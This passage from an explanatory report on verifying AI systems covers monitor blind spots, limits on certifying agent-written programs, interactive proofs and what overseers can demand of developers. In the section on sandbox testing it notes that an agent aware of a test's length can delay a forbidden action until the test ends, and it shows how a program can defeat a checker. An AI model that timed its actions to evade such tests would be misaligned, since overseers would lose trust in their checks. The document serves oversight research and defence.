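The developer could measure how often the monitor misses the model's failures, but this would take as many tests as testing the complete system directly. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of the failures takes about 300 of them. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, collecting 300 failures takes 30 million tests. Importance sampling can reduce this number, but only if the developer knows where to look for failures.

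Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding learned components with simpler guards that engineers can understand almost completely. But they note that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually requires another learned model. Two models trained on similar pictures may both fail to detect the same unlit lorry. An attacker who knows about both safeguards will look for inputs that defeat them together, which makes shared failures more likely.

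### Agents that write their own programs

A monitor that enforces an exact rule avoids a classifier's mistakes. But some AI agents write and run programs, and an overseer may want to know whether a program is safe before it starts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no gatekeeper can determine this for every program.

The gatekeeper in this work knows the rules, can read the code and has unlimited time. The rules let it accept a program only on evidence that a machine can check in a finite number of steps. Pérez-Acle considers three rules.

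| Rule | Can a rulebook identify every program that breaks it? | Can a rulebook identify every program that obeys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a rule forbids an action, running a program until it performs that action proves a violation. But a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still break the rule on the next one. Checking that a program keeps a secret is harder, because even a leak can be impossible to confirm. If a program publishes a number when the secret is 1 and has so far published nothing when the secret is 0, it may be leaking the secret, or it may just be slow to publish the same number in the second case.

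Some of these programs are short and easy to read. Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as still open, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers in order and perform the forbidden action if it finds an exception. This program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper that certified it would have proved the conjecture. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the program passed every test of up to a million steps, but any exception would lie above 4 × 10¹⁸.

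Every sound rulebook fails to accept some safe program, so a better rulebook can't solve the problem. One such program searches for evidence that the rulebook accepts it, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds any. If the rulebook accepted this program, the program would find that evidence and perform the forbidden action. A sound rulebook therefore never accepts it, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe. Extending the rulebook to accept this program makes a new rulebook, which fails to accept another safe program.

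The omitted program is only slightly longer than the certifier. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple certifiers, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its certifier. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a related result for any sound verifier whose proofs a program can list, regardless of the verifier's computing power.

#### What a time limit changes

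A gatekeeper can always find out whether a program performs a forbidden action within, say, a million steps by running it for that long in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the action has no real effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict about that program that arrives well before the limit is wrong.

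The same argument applies to computers with limited memory. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and a program can pass through a huge number of them before it does anything forbidden. A checker that is faster than the sandbox on every program must sometimes return "unknown" or make mistakes.

#### A list that is good enough

The gatekeeper can still be useful without classifying every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Programs that are safe but unnecessary can be on the list or off it.

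Suppose a company wants an agent to produce sales reports. The list of allowed programs could contain those that read certain tables, add up columns and save the result in one folder. A simple checker can recognise such programs from their code. Linux uses this approach for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to its core. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. No checker can accept every safe program an agent might write and reject every unsafe one.

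Simple lists can also be very restrictive. Pérez-Acle tested one on every system in a set of tiny models, where exact answers are available. The list admitted no unsafe systems. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

#### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

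Longer tests didn't remove every error. When Pérez-Acle tested whether programs kept a secret, between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs failed at every test length from 64 steps up. These programs publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the two outputs differ in length whenever the test stops.

A short sandbox run catches nearly every forbidden action in random programs. But agents don't write random programs, and an agent that knows how long the test lasts can delay a forbidden action until it is over. The result should reassure an overseer worried about accidents, but not one who suspects that an agent is trying to get around the rules.

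Pérez-Acle also draws a practical lesson about writing rules. A gatekeeper can confirm compliance with "publish a signed statement before acting" from a finite record, while "never leak data" requires either a restricted list or a check while the program runs. The forbidden action in the theorem is also a precisely defined event, and deciding which events count as harm is a separate problem.

### Moving the work to the developer

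An overseer doesn't have to solve the hard verification problem if it can require the developer to solve or avoid it. The easiest way to avoid it is to restrict the model or its use enough that the property can be proved. A developer can use a smaller network, allow fewer inputs or choose a design that guarantees the property. If a verifier proves an aircraft network safe only at distances above 1,000 feet, the aircraft can use the network at those distances and a conventional program closer in.

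The overseer can also require evidence that is easy to check. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper runs only a short proof checker. AI has made this much more practical for software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains why by quoting the British research agency ARIA: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This holds because a sound checker rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it.

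*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one formal-methods specialist with consumer AI subscriptions built a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design, with machine-checked verification at each layer. The paper argues that verification saves money at this speed, because people can't otherwise rely on so much AI-written code. It doesn't claim that others would get the same results.

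These methods are less useful when even the shortest proof that a network has the property is enormous. A developer with enough computing power may still be able to convince an overseer with much less that the property holds, if the overseer can ask questions.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover and uses random choices to catch lies. The standard example comes from work in 1990 by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It lets a developer prove that a logic formula has no solution, which is equivalent to proving a property of the network built from that formula. Take the formula

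> (a or b) and (not a) and (not b).

To turn it into arithmetic, write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not a" with 1 − a and "a or b" with a + b − ab, and multiply the parts:

> P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b).

P is 1 for every solution and 0 for every other assignment, so the sum of P over the four assignments is the number of solutions. The developer claims that this number is 0.

1. The developer adds P(a, 0) and P(a, 1) and sends the result, a(1 − a).
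2. The overseer checks that the values of this expression at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 0, as claimed. It then picks a random number for a, say 5, where the expression equals −20.
3. The developer sends P(5, b), which is −4(5 − 4b)(1 − b).
4. The overseer checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to −20. It then picks a random b, say 3, where the expression equals −56.
5. The overseer calculates P(5, 3) from the original formula and also gets −56, so it accepts the claim.

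A developer who lies about the number of solutions must send a wrong expression at some point. That expression matches the correct one at only a few values, so checking a random value will almost certainly expose the lie. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the overseer needs 100 short rounds. The arithmetic stays small because it uses only remainders after division by a large prime. If the overseer picks each value from about 10¹⁸ numbers, a lie has less than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of succeeding.

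Interaction lets the overseer check the developer's claim quickly, without going through the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, even when every written proof is too long to read. The developer may still have to go through them, because interaction doesn't make it easier to find out whether the property holds.

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied the idea to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). Their verifier checks a claim that a model is nearly as accurate as the best model of its type. This takes far fewer labelled examples than training does for one type of model, but almost as many for another, in which case the overseer might as well train the model again. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so rare dangerous failures can remain.

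Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum later trained a model to prove each of its answers. One of their tasks is finding the largest number that divides two others. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159 and adds that 53 = 212 − 159. Anyone can check that 53 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 53. The user can ignore any answer the model can't prove, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

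This works because "greatest common divisor", unlike "dangerous help", has an exact definition. One proposal for less precise questions is to have two AI systems debate, so that a human judge only has to settle one small point on which they disagree, though the judge still has to get that point right.

A lender could use zero-knowledge proofs to keep its weights secret, but the main obstacle is the amount of computation they require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) traces this computation from the AI task down to the chip and identifies areas where tests of specialised proof hardware still fall short of AI workloads.

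### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think developers should aim for proofs about what advanced AI does in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a programme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. A shield for a learned controller is a small example. It has a model of the tank or the road, a set of unsafe states, and a calculation of which actions are safe.

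Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the proposal goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use for bridges and buildings. An engineer needs to predict loads and stresses, whereas a guarantee against the worst uses of AI would have to cover biology and human behaviour. Dickson doubts that anyone can specify such physical and social harms well enough for a proof to rule them out.

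A DNA synthesis company can prove that its software never sends its synthesizer a sequence on a fixed list. But nobody has a model that reliably predicts whether a sequence that isn't on the list could start an epidemic, which depends on how it behaves in human bodies and how people react to an outbreak.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a researcher who works on this approach with the physicist Max Tegmark replied that developers should design systems so that verifiers can prove them safe. The halting problem concerns arbitrary programs, and designers can choose programs that avoid it. Pérez-Acle's list of admissible programs supports this reply. The researcher also expected AI to make both the threats and the mathematical tools much stronger, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 have confirmed the prediction about tools for software. But neither point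 answers Dickson's doubts about specification, because someone would still have to define an epidemic in the verifier's language, even if the verifier could prove anything.

#### Does hardness make safe AI impossible?

Yao (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding in *The Alignment Trap* that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules a system should follow, but according to Yao, safety-critical engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail. Yao supports the conclusion with five mathematical arguments. Two of these are that verification is coNP-complete and that safe models have "measure zero" among all possible models, so a model chosen at random is almost certainly unsafe.

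The aircraft networks are a counterexample to that conclusion, since engineers already had a table of the right advice, and verifiers have proved several of the networks' safety properties despite the worst-case hardness. Safety-critical engineering also doesn't require a complete list of failures, since aviation rules limit how often failures may occur.

The argument from measure zero assumes something close to a random choice, but developers choose designs deliberately. For example, the weight settings that make a credit model completely ignore an applicant's sex also have measure zero, yet a lender can get such a model by deleting one field from the form.

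Yao says that verification stays hard even when the overseer tolerates some error, but uses "error" to mean both the share of inputs with unsafe outputs and the distance by which an input may change. The second meaning still requires a safe output for every input. If the overseer tolerates a small share of unsafe outputs, random tests can measure that share without a proof.

Much of the conclusion also comes from Yao's assumption that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it never causes a catastrophe on any input. Under that definition, a system that nobody can verify is automatically unsafe, even if it would never fail.

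Yao's argument is stronger for a general-purpose system that could cause enormous harm. As the possible damage grows, the tolerable failure rate shrinks until it is lower than tests can establish. Yao lists three options: limit what AI can do, accept some risk that nobody can rule out, or find safety methods that don't rely on checking behaviour against a specification. Developers can combine them, for example by keeping a model away from dangerous equipment and accepting the risk that remains.

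Systems that change their own code add a further difficulty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. An overseer can require new evidence for each version, which is practical for a model that changes twice a year but probably not for one that rewrites itself every hour.

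#### Where researchers expect formal methods to help

Much recent work on proof concerns the software that AI runs on, including a 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) gives the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Even a confident "yes" would be little evidence of whether anyone can prove that a model behaves safely.

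*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. It predicts that AI-written code will make such proofs practical at scale, but describes them as a way to secure many vulnerable components, not to eliminate all risk.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has also funded work of this kind, including Keystone, a project that aims to build software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* explains that companies often share a graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's queries to another. A proof could rule out many such faults.

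### What to demand in the three cases

An overseer can reasonably demand a proof for the aircraft network, because the network is small, the inputs are few and the properties are precise. The developer should supply a proof that an independent program can check, with a margin for rounding, and pilots and engineers should review the properties. Verification is worth doing even when it doesn't produce a certificate. Cofer (2023) describes the analysis of another collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

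If the verifier returns "unknown" for part of the input space, the developer can divide that part further or keep using the old lookup table there. The table takes up more memory, but that is a small drawback compared with the risk of relying on an unproved network when a collision is possible. Simulated encounters are still necessary because the proof covers only the network's advice.

For the lending model, the overseer can require the lender to leave out protected attributes and to use a design in which the score moves in the right direction when, say, a missed payment is added. Both properties then hold exactly, without the lender having to run a verifier. The lender should also publish approval rates with confidence intervals, let an auditor search for badly treated subgroups, and commit to one version of the model.

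The break-even formula is a poor guide for lending decisions. If a decision is worth $200 to the lender and an unfair refusal costs the applicant $5,000, the formula allows one unfair refusal in every 25 decisions. Under discrimination law, a company usually can't justify treating some people unfairly by showing that the business as a whole is profitable. A proof that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision is therefore valuable even if violations would be rare. If the verifier returns "unknown", the lender can switch to a simpler model, which will often be nearly as accurate on a form with 20 fields.

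Nobody can yet prove that a language-model assistant never gives dangerous help, so the overseer has to rely on other evidence. For common failures, such as bad advice about a medicine, the developer can estimate the rate from realistic conversations and compare it with a limit set in advance. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes methods that certify the risk of catastrophic conversations and give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red-teaming. An overseer should ask which conversations such a certificate covers, because a guarantee about randomly sampled conversations may not hold for people who deliberately word their requests to get help building a weapon.

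For the worst misuse, testing alone can't show that a model meets the break-even threshold. If a failure could cost $10 billion and an ordinary conversation is worth $1, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 in 10 billion, and confirming it would take about 30 billion tests without a failure. The overseer can instead ask how many hours skilled attackers needed to get past the safeguards, whether the monitor catches this model's own failures, and how quickly the developer can block a newly published attack. If the answers are poor, the developer can withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public version or offer them only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

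An assistant that can act needs stricter limits than one that only writes text. The programs it runs should come from a checkable list or run in a sandbox, and its account should have access only to what it needs. The developer can prove that the software enforces these limits, even though nobody can prove what the model will try to do. The overseer can also require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as large payments, if there are few enough requests for that person to read each one.
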